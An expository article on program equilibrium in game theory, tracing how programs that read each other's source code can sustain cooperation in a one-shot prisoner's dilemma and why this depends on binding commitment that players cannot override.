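# Program equilibrium and the commitment it assumes

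## The prisoner's dilemma, binding agreements and conditional promises

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for situations in which people submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the others' source code before acting. The name comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The concept is best known for its application to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The usual theory predicts that neither will cooperate if they play only once and choose for themselves, but if they play through programs that can read each other, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

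### The payoff table

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners deciding whether to testify against each other. In Tennenholtz's version, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would most like to keep his own closed while the other opens his. His second choice is that both open, his third is that neither does, and his last is to be the only one who opens. Opening is "cooperate" and keeping it closed is "defect". Neither programmer sees the other's decision before making his own.

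With numbers attached, and Row's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs stand for everything the players care about, so any guilt a player would feel about taking the 5 should already be included in that number. The argument that follows depends only on the order of the four payoffs, 5 > 3 > 1 > 0.

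A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the choice from Row's side. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is Row's best response in both cases, so game theorists say that it *strictly dominates* cooperating. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

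A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing their choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the table. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

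Players may also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action, but this doesn't help here. If Column cooperates with probability p, Row expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting. Defecting gives Row 1 + p more, which is at least 1 for any p.

The same formula gives each player's *minimax value*, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Row's best reply to any mixture is to defect, which gives Row 1 + 4p. Column minimizes this by setting p to zero, which leaves Row with 1, so the minimax value is 1 for each player. Row can also guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, without knowing anything about Column. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, J. V. Howard (1988) counts that guarantee as a separate argument for defection, alongside the Nash equilibrium and dominance arguments,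 and he thinks dominance is the strongest of the three.

The usual way to sustain cooperation is to repeat the game. If the players will meet again indefinitely, each can threaten to punish a defection in one round by defecting in the next, and cooperation can then be an equilibrium. This fails if both players know the number of rounds, because they defect in the last round and so have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) observe in *Program equilibrium* that a one-shot game seems to leave no room for such punishment. The game is over by the time a player learns that the other has defected.

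### Agreements with and without enforcement

Suppose the two programmers could talk beforehand. They would presumably agree to cooperate. But talking would not change the payoffs, so each would still do better by defecting when they later chose separately.

A contract enforced by a court can make cooperation the dominant action. Suppose the court fines anyone who defects 3 units of payoff. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect.

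Game theory has traditionally been divided by whether players are assumed to have such contracts available. *Cooperative* game theorists assume that players can make binding agreements, and study which groups will form and how they will share their gains. In *non-cooperative* game theory, which doesn't make this assumption, an agreement has to hold because no player gains by breaking it. This is why *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) can describe a Nash equilibrium as a "self-enforcing agreement". Despite the name, non-cooperative theorists often study cooperation, but they can't assume that somebody will enforce it.

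Program equilibrium formally belongs to non-cooperative game theory, since Tennenholtz defines it as a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs. His model contains no contracts or fines, yet it yields 3 for each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs one would expect if they had signed a binding agreement to cooperate. Some part of the set-up must replace the court that would enforce such an agreement. The central puzzle of the subject is which part does this and whether real players have it.

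### Commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling made self-binding a respectable subject of study. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than the book itself.

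In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but saying "not a dollar more" wouldn't convince the seller, since both know he'd give way. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. He would now really refuse to pay more than $16,000, so a seller who would rather sell at that price than not at all has to accept.

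The bet helps the buyer only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it. If the seller cannot see it, the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing. Schelling noticed that the second condition is less secure than it looks. The seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. *Commitment power* is the ability to fix one's later behaviour now, so that one cannot depart from it even when departing would be to one's advantage. How much of it a person has depends on laws, institutions and who else can be brought into the negotiation.

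Schelling also discussed sending an agent whose instructions are visibly hard or impossible to change, which is the closest thing in the essay to submitting a program. He warned that if two bargainers commit themselves by letter and the letters cross in the post, each may be bound to a price that the other is bound to refuse.

### "I will cooperate if you will"

An unconditional commitment doesn't help Row in the prisoner's dilemma. If Row visibly binds itself to cooperate, Column defects and Row gets 0. If Row binds itself to defect, Column defects too and each gets 1, the same as without a commitment. Row needs a *conditional commitment* to cooperate if Column does and defect otherwise.

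Suppose Column believes Row's promise and moves first. If Column cooperates, Row will too, and Column gets 3. If Column defects, Row will also defect, and Column gets 1. Column therefore cooperates. The promise has to be binding because, once Column has cooperated, Row could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. If Column suspects that Row is free to do so, the promise helps neither of them.

When both players move at once, Row can't see Column's action before choosing, so the condition "if you will" has no observed action to refer to. According to Van der Hoek and colleagues, the difficulty is that each prisoner has to commit to one action or the other but wants a commitment contingent on the other's commitment, and it is hard to say precisely what that would be. Schelling doesn't settle the matter because, as Bastianello and Ismail point out, he speaks of committing to a conditional choice without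 making entirely clear whether the players move in turn or together.

One way to make it precise is to have both players send a referee a rule instead of an action, which is the arrangement Bastianello and Ismail study. With two actions there are four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, do the opposite of the other player. The referee looks for a pair of actions that fits both rules. Working through all sixteen combinations gives the following, with Row's action first, C for cooperate and D for defect:

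| Row's rule | Column: always C | Column: always D | Column: copy | Column: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **Always D** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| **Copy** | C, C | D, D | C, C or D, D | nothing fits |
| **Opposite** | D, C | C, D | nothing fits | C, D or D, C |

Twelve of the sixteen combinations of rules determine what both players do, and four don't. When a copier meets a player who does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. When two copiers meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them. The second failure is more awkward, because two copiers are players who have each promised to cooperate if the other will.

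Bastianello and Ismail repair this with extra provisions. If several outcomes fit and one of them is at least as good for everybody as the rest, it counts as the agreement. If the rules leave the outcome unsettled, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. Two copiers then cooperate for 3 each, and neither gains by switching, since "always defect" would bring 1 and "opposite" would bring 0. The simultaneous promise can therefore work, but this depends in good part on the provisions, which two promises of "I will cooperate if you will" do not imply.

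### From metagames to programs

An earlier approach avoided the circularity by ranking the players. In Nigel Howard's 1971 book on *metagames*, one player chooses a rule of this kind while the other chooses a plain action. On the payoffs above, one layer of rules isn't enough. If Column's rule is "copy", Row does best to cooperate, but Column would then do better by changing its rule to "always defect" and taking 5. A second layer lets Row's action depend on which rule Column has adopted. If Row cooperates when Column's rule is "copy" and defects otherwise, Column gets 3 by copying and at most 1 with any other rule, while Row gets 3 by cooperating with a copier and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, and there is no circularity because Column responds to an action and Row responds to a rule. However, the players are no longer in the same position, and the original dilemma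 gives no reason why Row should be the one who responds to the other's rule.

J. V. Howard, a different Howard, started from an argument that Anatol Rapoport had put forward in 1966. Rapoport argued that two perfectly rational players in identical situations must reach the same decision, so they can only get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, and both should cooperate. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and did not want to get into free will and backwards causation to assess it. He replaced the people with programs, each of which receives the other's program as data. He took the idea of letting players recognise each other's type from Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with their Gödel numbers (numerical codes for their complete descriptions) written on their foreheads.

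Howard proposed a program for such a contest, MIRROR, which cooperates if its opponent is an identical program and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot. The more obvious approach is to simulate the opponent before choosing a reply, but Howard saw that two such programs would simulate each other for ever. He printed a BASIC program that recognises itself to show that a program can do so.

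He also imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each playing every other program once. With his payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each defector scores 9 and each MIRROR scores 13. With the payoffs used here, each defector would still score 9, but each MIRROR would score 17 (four games at 3 and five at 1). Defection still dominates cooperation in every game, but the MIRROR programs score higher because a MIRROR opponent's action depends on what kind of program it faces.

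As his article was going to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee, at the University of Western Ontario, had already independently established the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions".

Ariel Rubinstein returned to the question in his 1998 book on bounded rationality. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not a usable instruction, because it doesn't determine what the players do when both follow it. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" is usable, because whether two programs are alike depends on their texts, which exist before anybody acts.

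Tennenholtz named the idea and gave it a general definition in 2004, extending it from the prisoner's dilemma to other games with any number of players. Van der Hoek and colleagues credit J. V. Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it, which seems fair if McAfee shares the credit for introducing it. Tennenholtz traced the essential ingredient back to von Neumann's "first draft", an early account of how a computer should work. On Tennenholtz's reading, the draft treats a program both as a set of instructions for the machine to carry out and as a file that any program, including itself, can read and compare. A promise to cooperate with a copy of oneself needs both roles, because the program must compare files to check the condition and run instructions to cooperate. As Tennenholtz notes, von Neumann was founding game theory with Morgenstern at about the same time.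 But the argument also needs equilibrium analysis of non-cooperative games, which arrived only in the 1950s.

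## Setting up a game played by programs and checking an equilibrium

The *base game* is an ordinary game with a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Here it is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The *program game* keeps these actions and payoffs, but each player submits a program that chooses their action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls this an open-source game and has language models write the programs in Python.

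### The language and the programs it allows

The players need a common programming language because it determines which programs they can submit, and one can't check for a Nash equilibrium without knowing what else each player could have submitted. Tennenholtz therefore specified the grammar of a small language. Its programs can store a value, compare two items (including the texts of whole programs), branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, and issue a DO command that names the action to play. The language has no loops, so every program runs from top to bottom and stops. To check that a program is acceptable, one confirms that each branch ends in a valid DO.

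Programs have to halt because a program that runs forever never produces an action, and without an action there is no payoff to compare. Tennenholtz would accept a richer language if every program in it reached a DO command whatever programs it played against. This is hard to enforce in a language like Python, since no procedure can tell for every program whether it will halt. A game in such a language needs some other rule, and the literature contains several.

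Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only programs from a "mutually halting" set, in which every program stops when it runs on any other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, mentions instead treating a program that never halts as having chosen a default action, such as defecting. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, recalls a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold that disqualified any program exceeding its time limit.

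Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and they compare a player's program only with alternatives that do halt against the others. On its own, this rule would admit odd equilibria. Suppose Row submits a program that defects against always-cooperate and runs forever against any other text, and Column submits always-cooperate. Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. Column could secure 1 in the base game by defecting, but here any other program would make Row's program run forever, so no alternative has a payoff and the pair counts as an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by restricting the programs so that none can fail to halt for strategic reasons. Assigning a default action to programs that don't halt also works. If that action is defection, Column can switch to always-defect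 and get 1, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium.

A time limit with a default action is probably the easiest choice for someone running a real program game, because the interpreter (the machine or institution that runs the programs) can apply it without proving anything about the programs.

Players may also submit faulty programs. Tennenholtz gives a player who does so a payoff worse than any in the base game, and gives every other player a payoff better than any in it. Nobody then has a reason to submit a faulty program, so such programs don't affect his results. But these payoffs lie outside the payoff table, so an interpreter that only reads off actions can't impose them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could instead treat a faulty program as a defection. The program would then be equivalent to always-defect, whose payoffs are already in the table.

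### Submitting, reading and playing

Each player submits one program without seeing the other's. The players may talk beforehand and even agree on a text, but neither can wait to see the other's submission before writing their own. Once both programs are submitted, the interpreter gives each one the texts of both, so the programs have information their writers lacked. It then runs them and records the action each returns. Van der Hoek and colleagues describe a program in an n-player game as a function that takes n texts, including its own, and returns an action.

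A program needs some access to its own text to recognise a copy of itself. It can't contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the program that contains it. Tennenholtz's language solves this with a built-in term, MY PROGRAM, which refers to the text of the program in which it appears. Cooper and colleagues likewise assume that every program has access to its own source code.

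Oesterheld notes that the same results hold without this help if the players write *quines*, which are programs that can reproduce their own text. A quine stores a template of itself with one gap, together with an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. Carrying out the instruction produces the quine's full text.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz didn't even need MY PROGRAM. His version of CliqueBot is:

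- IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate, ELSE defect.

P1 and P2 are the texts that players 1 and 2 submitted. The program compares these two texts, one of which is its own. The language also has a term, MY INDEX, for the number of the player who submitted the program. This term is useful when the players have agreed on different actions, because it lets identical programs choose a different action for each player.

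Designers must also decide whether a program may choose its action at random. Tennenholtz lets programs output a mixed strategy, which in the prisoner's dilemma is a pair of probabilities. DO(1, 0) means "cooperate", DO(0, 1) means "defect", and DO(0.5, 0.5) means "toss a coin". A computer that stores a probability in k binary digits can match the intended value only to within 2⁻ᵏ. Cooper and colleagues get random actions from deterministic programs by giving them random numbers as an extra input. In one version each program has its own private sequence, and in another the programs also share a sequence.

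In *A commitment folk theorem*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), players instead choose *commitment devices*, a broader class that includes programs, lawyers and newspaper advertisements. Each device outputs a definite action, so any randomising happens earlier, when the player picks the device.

The timing of a random choice can matter. In one example game, a trend-setter and a copier each choose between two styles, and the trend-setter gets 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match. The copier can hold the trend-setter to an average of 2 by choosing at random. But if the text of the copier's device names style A, the trend-setter's device can read it and choose style B for a payoff of 3. If the copier's device instead outputs even odds, its text reveals only the odds. CliqueBot doesn't need to randomize, because its punishment is to defect, which works just as well when the other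 player can predict it.

Finally, the players' actions take effect together, as in any one-shot game. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs only has to determine the actions and need not be the authority that carries them out. The payoffs in the program game are still those from the actions the programs chose, so the model assumes that nobody replaces a program's action after the programs have read each other.

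### The definition

Let run(P, Q) be the action that program P outputs when the other player's text is Q. If Row submits P and Column submits Q, Row plays run(P, Q) and Column plays run(Q, P). Let U(P, Q) be Row's payoff from those two actions in the base game, and V(P, Q) be Column's payoff. If the programs randomise, these are expected payoffs.

The pair (P, Q) is a *program equilibrium* if both of these conditions hold:

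- U(P, Q) ≥ U(P′, Q) for every program P′ that Row could have submitted;
- V(P, Q) ≥ V(P, Q′) for every program Q′ that Column could have submitted.

With more players, each player has one such condition, which holds all the other players' programs fixed. These conditions are the definition of a Nash equilibrium, applied to the program game instead of the base game.

The two games differ in what stays fixed when a player considers a change. In the base game, Row asks what would happen if it switched from cooperating to defecting while Column still cooperated. In the program game, Row asks what would happen if it switched from P to P′ while Column's program was still Q. Column's action may then change even though its program doesn't, because Q reads the text of Row's program, and run(Q, P′) may be a different action from run(Q, P).

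### Why two CliqueBots are an equilibrium

If both players submit CliqueBot, the two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

If Row submits a different program while Column keeps CliqueBot, the texts differ, so Column's program defects. Row's new program cooperates with some probability q, which may be 0 or 1. Against a defector, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so its expected payoff is 0 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − q. This is at most 1, which is less than the 3 Row gets when both players submit CliqueBot. The same argument applies to Column. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

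The proof covers every program Row might write because it uses only the fact that the new program's text is different. It also doesn't depend on the size of the temptation payoff, so raising it from 5 to 500 would leave the equilibrium intact. To get that payoff, Row would have to defect while Column cooperated, but Column's program cooperates only with a text that would make Row cooperate too. In the earlier example, where a court fined defectors 3 units, a larger temptation would have required a larger fine.

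### Mutual defection survives

The table below gives the payoffs when each player chooses one of three programs: CliqueBot, a program that always cooperates, or a program that always defects. Row's payoff is listed first. The payoffs come from running each pair of programs on the base game.

| Row's program | Column: CliqueBot | Column: always cooperate | Column: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
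| **CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pair of programs is an equilibrium if Row's payoff is the highest in its column and Column's payoff is the highest in its row, ties allowed. The best reply to CliqueBot is CliqueBot, which gets 3. Against always-defect, CliqueBot and always-defect both get 1, and always-cooperate gets 0. The two equilibria are CliqueBot against itself and always-defect against itself. CliqueBot against always-defect is not an equilibrium because the defector could get 3 instead of 1 by switching to CliqueBot.

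Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the players can submit any program. A program that always defects ignores the text it receives, so if Column submits it, Row can change only its own action. Row's best response is then to defect, as in the base game. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player in a base game has a definite action and no player gains by changing it alone, the programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium. Letting programs read each other therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium to the prisoner's dilemma without removing the old one, and the players may end up in either.

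With the payoffs in the table, though, a player who expects the other to submit always-defect loses nothing by submitting CliqueBot, since both programs get 1 against always-defect. If the other player submits CliqueBot instead, the player gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot but only 1 by submitting always-defect.

Kalai and colleagues give a similar table for a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Whatever the other spouse does, hiring a flexible lawyer works at least as well as the other options, and sometimes better. A spouse can also decline to commit and play the game in person, in which case no lawyer can react to the action that spouse picks. Submitting an always-defect program differs from declining to commit,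 because the other program can still read its text.

CliqueBot is not the best submission against every program. Suppose Row submits CliqueBot and Column submits a version with one extra space in its text. Both programs defect because their texts differ, and each player gets 1. Row would have got 3 by copying Column's version. Every spelling of CliqueBot forms a cooperative equilibrium with itself and with no other spelling, so the players have to settle on one. Caspar Oesterheld says in his interview with Filan that players can sometimes talk beforehand and agree to submit the same program, but that this becomes very difficult if they write complicated programs independently and at different times.

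No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, as van der Hoek and colleagues pointed out when they considered a program that cooperates with any program that behaves as it does. Comparing the programs' texts is a cruder test, but any computer can do it.

### Promises about actions and promises about texts

CliqueBot's condition refers to a text. If two players simultaneously make promises that refer to each other's actions instead, there may be no outcome in which both promises are kept. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If the first shop charges x dollars, the second must charge x − 50. The first must then charge x − 100, which contradicts the assumption that it charged x, so the shops cannot both keep their promises at any pair of prices. If they tried to set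 their prices by responding to each other in turn, the prices would fall by $50 at each step and never settle.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma to a matcher and a mismatcher, the copier and the player of opposites from the earlier table of rules.

Van der Hoek and colleagues show that such promises are unreliable in general. They call an outcome *coherent* if each player's action satisfies the condition that player attached to it, and they construct pairs of promises in the prisoner's dilemma that have zero, one, two, three or four coherent outcomes. A single promise can rule out every outcome, for example when a player promises to cooperate if and only if that same player defects. If each player instead promises to cooperate if and only if that same player cooperates, all four outcomes are coherent, so the promises do not determine which one occurs.

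Kalai and colleagues' solution is to let a device respond only to the *device* the other player has chosen, not to the action that device produces. Every device must specify exactly one action for each device it might meet. Once both players have chosen, each player's action is whatever their device specifies against the other's. Each action depends only on the two chosen devices, not on the other action, so there is always exactly one outcome.

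For the shops, this means treating an advertisement as a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's *posted* price by $50, both charge $450. If the second posts $480 instead, the first charges $430 and the second still charges $450. These prices are definite, but they may surprise a customer who has read the advertisements, because in the first case both shops charge the same and in the second the shop that posted the lower price charges more. Kalai and colleagues would have the newspaper, or some legal body, check that the advertisements lead to well-defined prices and reject those that don't. Tennenholtz's grammar similarly excludes programs that don't lead to well-defined outcomes.

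The same is true of the matcher and the mismatcher. Once each device specifies an action for every device it might meet, the pair produces a definite outcome. But their actions must be either the same or different, so one of the devices won't do what its name suggests.

Access to the other player's text is also not enough to prevent circularity. As J. V. Howard saw, two programs that each run the other to copy its action will never finish. Such a program fails Kalai and colleagues' requirement that it specify an action for every text, and Tennenholtz's requirement that programs halt. Programs that simulate each other or prove things about each other need an added safeguard to make sure they stop. CliqueBot doesn't need one because it can compare two texts without working out what either program will do.

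## Why handing a program to an interpreter is a commitment

A program game runs in five steps: (1) the players write their programs, (2) they submit them, (3) the programs read each other, (4) each program outputs an action, and (5) the actions take effect. The players make their last decision at step 2. If a CliqueBot finds at step 3 that the other program's text matches its own, the other program is certain to cooperate, because it is making the same comparison and will get the same result. Defecting would then give a payoff of 5 and cooperating a payoff of 3, so a player who could look at the two texts at that moment and choose again would defect. CliqueBot cooperates because its text specifies cooperation after a match, and nobody can revise the text once the comparison is under way.

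As in the base game, cooperating is therefore not a best response to cooperation. The best response in a CliqueBot equilibrium is to *submit CliqueBot*, and the player decides this before the information that would tempt them to defect exists.

### Letting the players override their programs

Suppose the players get one more decision between steps 4 and 5. The interpreter shows both players both programs' texts and outputs. Each player then privately keeps their own program's output or replaces it with the other action. Such a replacement is an *override*.

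If both players have submitted CliqueBot, both programs output "cooperate". Row can let its output stand and get 3, or override it and get 5. Column has the same choice. If both override, each gets 1.

If players can override the interpreter's output, every equilibrium ends in mutual defection, whatever programs they submit. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which Row cooperated with positive probability. Row could submit the same text and plan to defect whatever the output. Column's program would read the same text as before, and Column would see the same texts and outputs, so Column would act as before. Where Row would have cooperated, defecting would gain Row 5 − 3 = 2 if Column cooperated and 1 − 0 = 1 if Column defected. Row would therefore do better by switching, so this could not have been an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Column.

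The earlier proof that two CliqueBots are an equilibrium relied on Row being unable to defect against Column without submitting a different text, to which Column's program would react. An override doesn't change the text, so Column's program won't react. The players may still submit CliqueBots, and the interpreter may still report that both cooperate, but neither player will act on the report.

In other base games, the programs' texts can still be useful. After seeing the texts and outputs, each player will override their program's output unless it is a best response to the other player's action. The actions they end up playing must therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The programs are then what game theorists call *cheap talk*, messages that aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. They can help players settle on one of the base game's equilibria, or on a lottery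 over several, but they can't add a new equilibrium.

Kalai and colleagues have an example, meant for a different purpose, in which talk would be enough. Two people each either insist on having a single indivisible item or yield it:

| | Column insists | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the programs output "insist" for Row and "yield" for Column. These outputs give Row 3 and Column 2, and a player who alone overrides their program's output gets 0. Both therefore let the outputs stand, although nothing obliges them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who could override would not let an output of mutual cooperation stand, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

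The general result would change if each player could see only their own program's output, and not the texts or the other output. The interpreter could then act as a mediator who gives each player a private recommendation. Game theorists call the stable outcomes of such a scheme *correlated equilibria*, and in some games these include outcomes that are not lotteries over Nash equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma is not one of those games, because a player told to cooperate would gain by defecting whatever the other had been told. Kalai and colleagues point out that a player who changes commitment devices may change the other player's action too, whereas a player who has received a mediator's message can no longer affect what the other does.

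### When the text has to be fixed

A player can rewrite a program as often as they like before the other program reads it, since only the final version counts. If they change it afterwards, the other program has based its decision on code that won't run. Suppose Row lets Column's CliqueBot read a program that matches its own text, waits for it to output "cooperate", and then swaps in a program that always defects before the interpreter runs Row's side. Row gets 5 and Column gets 0, just as if Row had overridden the output. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes to code after inspection among the difficulties for program equilibrium, along with code that the other side can't fully inspect.

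A program can also depart from the agreement through its inputs. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes two cars at an intersection that inspect each other's programs and, if these match, obey a shared signal. A car that had learned to misread the signal in its own favour would do better than one that read it correctly. The paper suggests that the problem might disappear if misreading required a change to the program, which the other car could then detect. That depends on whether the inspected text includes the component that interprets the signal. If the text covers only the decision rule, that component can have the same effect as an override. The paper also remarks that "some commitment to the game form itself appears to be needed".

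The interpreter must therefore do more than let programs read each other. It must show each program the same text that it runs for the other player, along with anything else that affects the output of that text. It must also ensure that the other player does what their program outputs.

### Commitment devices as programs

Program equilibrium needs commitment, and many commitments can be written as programs. In Kalai and colleagues' model, each commitment device has a *response function*, which gives its action against every possible opposing device.

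A program game fits this model without modification. The devices are the texts, and the response function of a text P is run(P, Q), the action that P outputs when the other text is Q.

Conversely, we can turn any finite list of devices into a program game. We name each device and write a text for it that contains its name and a list of instructions, such as "against *flexible*, cooperate; against *tough*, defect". If the interpreter accepts only these texts, the program game produces the same actions as the original devices.

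Players are restricted to listed texts because, if they could write their own, one of them could submit a text with the name *flexible* at the top and "always defect" underneath. CliqueBot doesn't have this weakness, since it compares the whole text, including the instructions that determine what the other program will do.

Kalai and colleagues' devices differ from Tennenholtz's programs in two ways, neither of which matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Their main theorem uses a continuum of devices, with one component that can be any number between 0 and 1, and there aren't enough finite texts to name them all. They also give a version with finitely many devices that approximates the result as closely as one likes. The second difference is that Tennenholtz's programs can randomise and the devices can't.

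The correspondence means the override argument applies beyond computers. Kalai and colleagues' examples of commitment include legal contracts, money-back guarantees, sales agents and an airline's web page that offers only limited options. A seller who could quietly refuse the refund, or an agent who could quietly ignore instructions, would be like a player with an override.

### Lawyers and voluntary commitment

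The divorce example from Kalai and colleagues, in which flexible lawyers cooperate only with each other and tough ones never do, is small enough to work through in full. Putting the prisoner's dilemma payoffs into its sixteen combinations gives this table, with her payoff first:

| Her choice | He: flexible lawyer | He: tough lawyer | He: in person, cooperative | He: in person, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
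| **Flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **In person, cooperative** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **In person, aggressive** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer never leaves her worse off than another choice would, but it leaves her better off than hiring a tough lawyer or being aggressive in person only if her husband also hires a flexible one. Game theorists call such a choice *weakly dominant*. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of the same work by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, used the term "dominant strategy equilibrium", and the published version has the more careful wording. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, but it is also an equilibrium for each to either hire a tough lawyer or be aggressive in person.

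The draft assumes that lawyers' fees are negligible, and the weak dominance depends on this. Suppose a lawyer costs f units of payoff. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3 − f. A spouse who instead dismisses their lawyer at the outset and is aggressive gets 1, so the cooperative equilibrium survives any fee up to 2. But against a spouse who will be aggressive in person, hiring a flexible lawyer brings 1 − f instead of 1. With any fee at all, a flexible lawyer is worth hiring only for a spouse who thinks the other is likely enough to hire one too.

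Kalai and colleagues call the two in-person options *neutral devices*, and these options make the game *voluntary*. A neutral device must play its action whatever the other player has chosen, and each of the other player's devices must respond the same way to every neutral device. So his lawyer can see that she has come without a lawyer, but can't see whether she is about to cooperate.

Tennenholtz's program game isn't voluntary in this sense, because even always-defect has a text that the other program can read. The interpreter could easily add the missing option by letting a player submit a sealed action and telling the other program only that this player has abstained. CliqueBot would defect against an abstainer, since an abstention isn't a copy of its text. Abstaining would bring a payoff of at most 1, so two players who submitted CliqueBot would still have no reason to change.

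In a voluntary commitment game, players can still choose to play the original game. Even if nobody takes that option, it matters because it means that the players who commit do so because they gain by it. Economists have another way to get cooperation from players who would otherwise defect, which is to give someone the authority to replace the game with a better-designed one and require the players to play it. The 2007 draft calls this the "brute force approach".

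Hiring a lawyer is voluntary only in that she can decline one before the lawyers meet. Once her flexible lawyer has established that he is facing another flexible lawyer, she can't send him away and be aggressive herself. If she could, she would get 5 and her husband would get 0.

We can check this in the model by adding a fifth option, an impostor lawyer who appears flexible but is aggressive towards everyone. Flexible lawyers can't tell him from an honest one, so they cooperate with him. He earns his client 5 against a flexible lawyer, where an honest flexible lawyer would earn 3, and 1 against another impostor, where the honest one would earn 0. Against the remaining options he does as well as the honest one. Nobody has a reason to hire an honest flexible lawyer any more, and in every equilibrium both sides are aggressive. An override amounts to adding this impostor to the menu, so cooperation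 can survive when a player openly refuses to commit, but not when the refusal is secret.

### Unconditional and conditional commitments

Players who can commit themselves also need the right kind of commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do, and observes that only the second kind is enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

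A pledge to cooperate whatever the other player does invites that player to defect, as the first example of a one-sided commitment showed. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) shows that commitments made by both players at the same time can also lead to inefficient outcomes. In the game it studies, both players first rule out some of their own actions and then choose among those that remain. An army that burns the bridge behind it has ruled out retreat, and a firm that builds a small factory has ruled out high output. These restrictions are binding, but they don't depend on what the other player gives up. In the games analysed, where each player picks a number from an interval, the outcomes are inefficient except in special cases. Making the commitments gradually over several rounds doesn't change which outcomes the players can reach.

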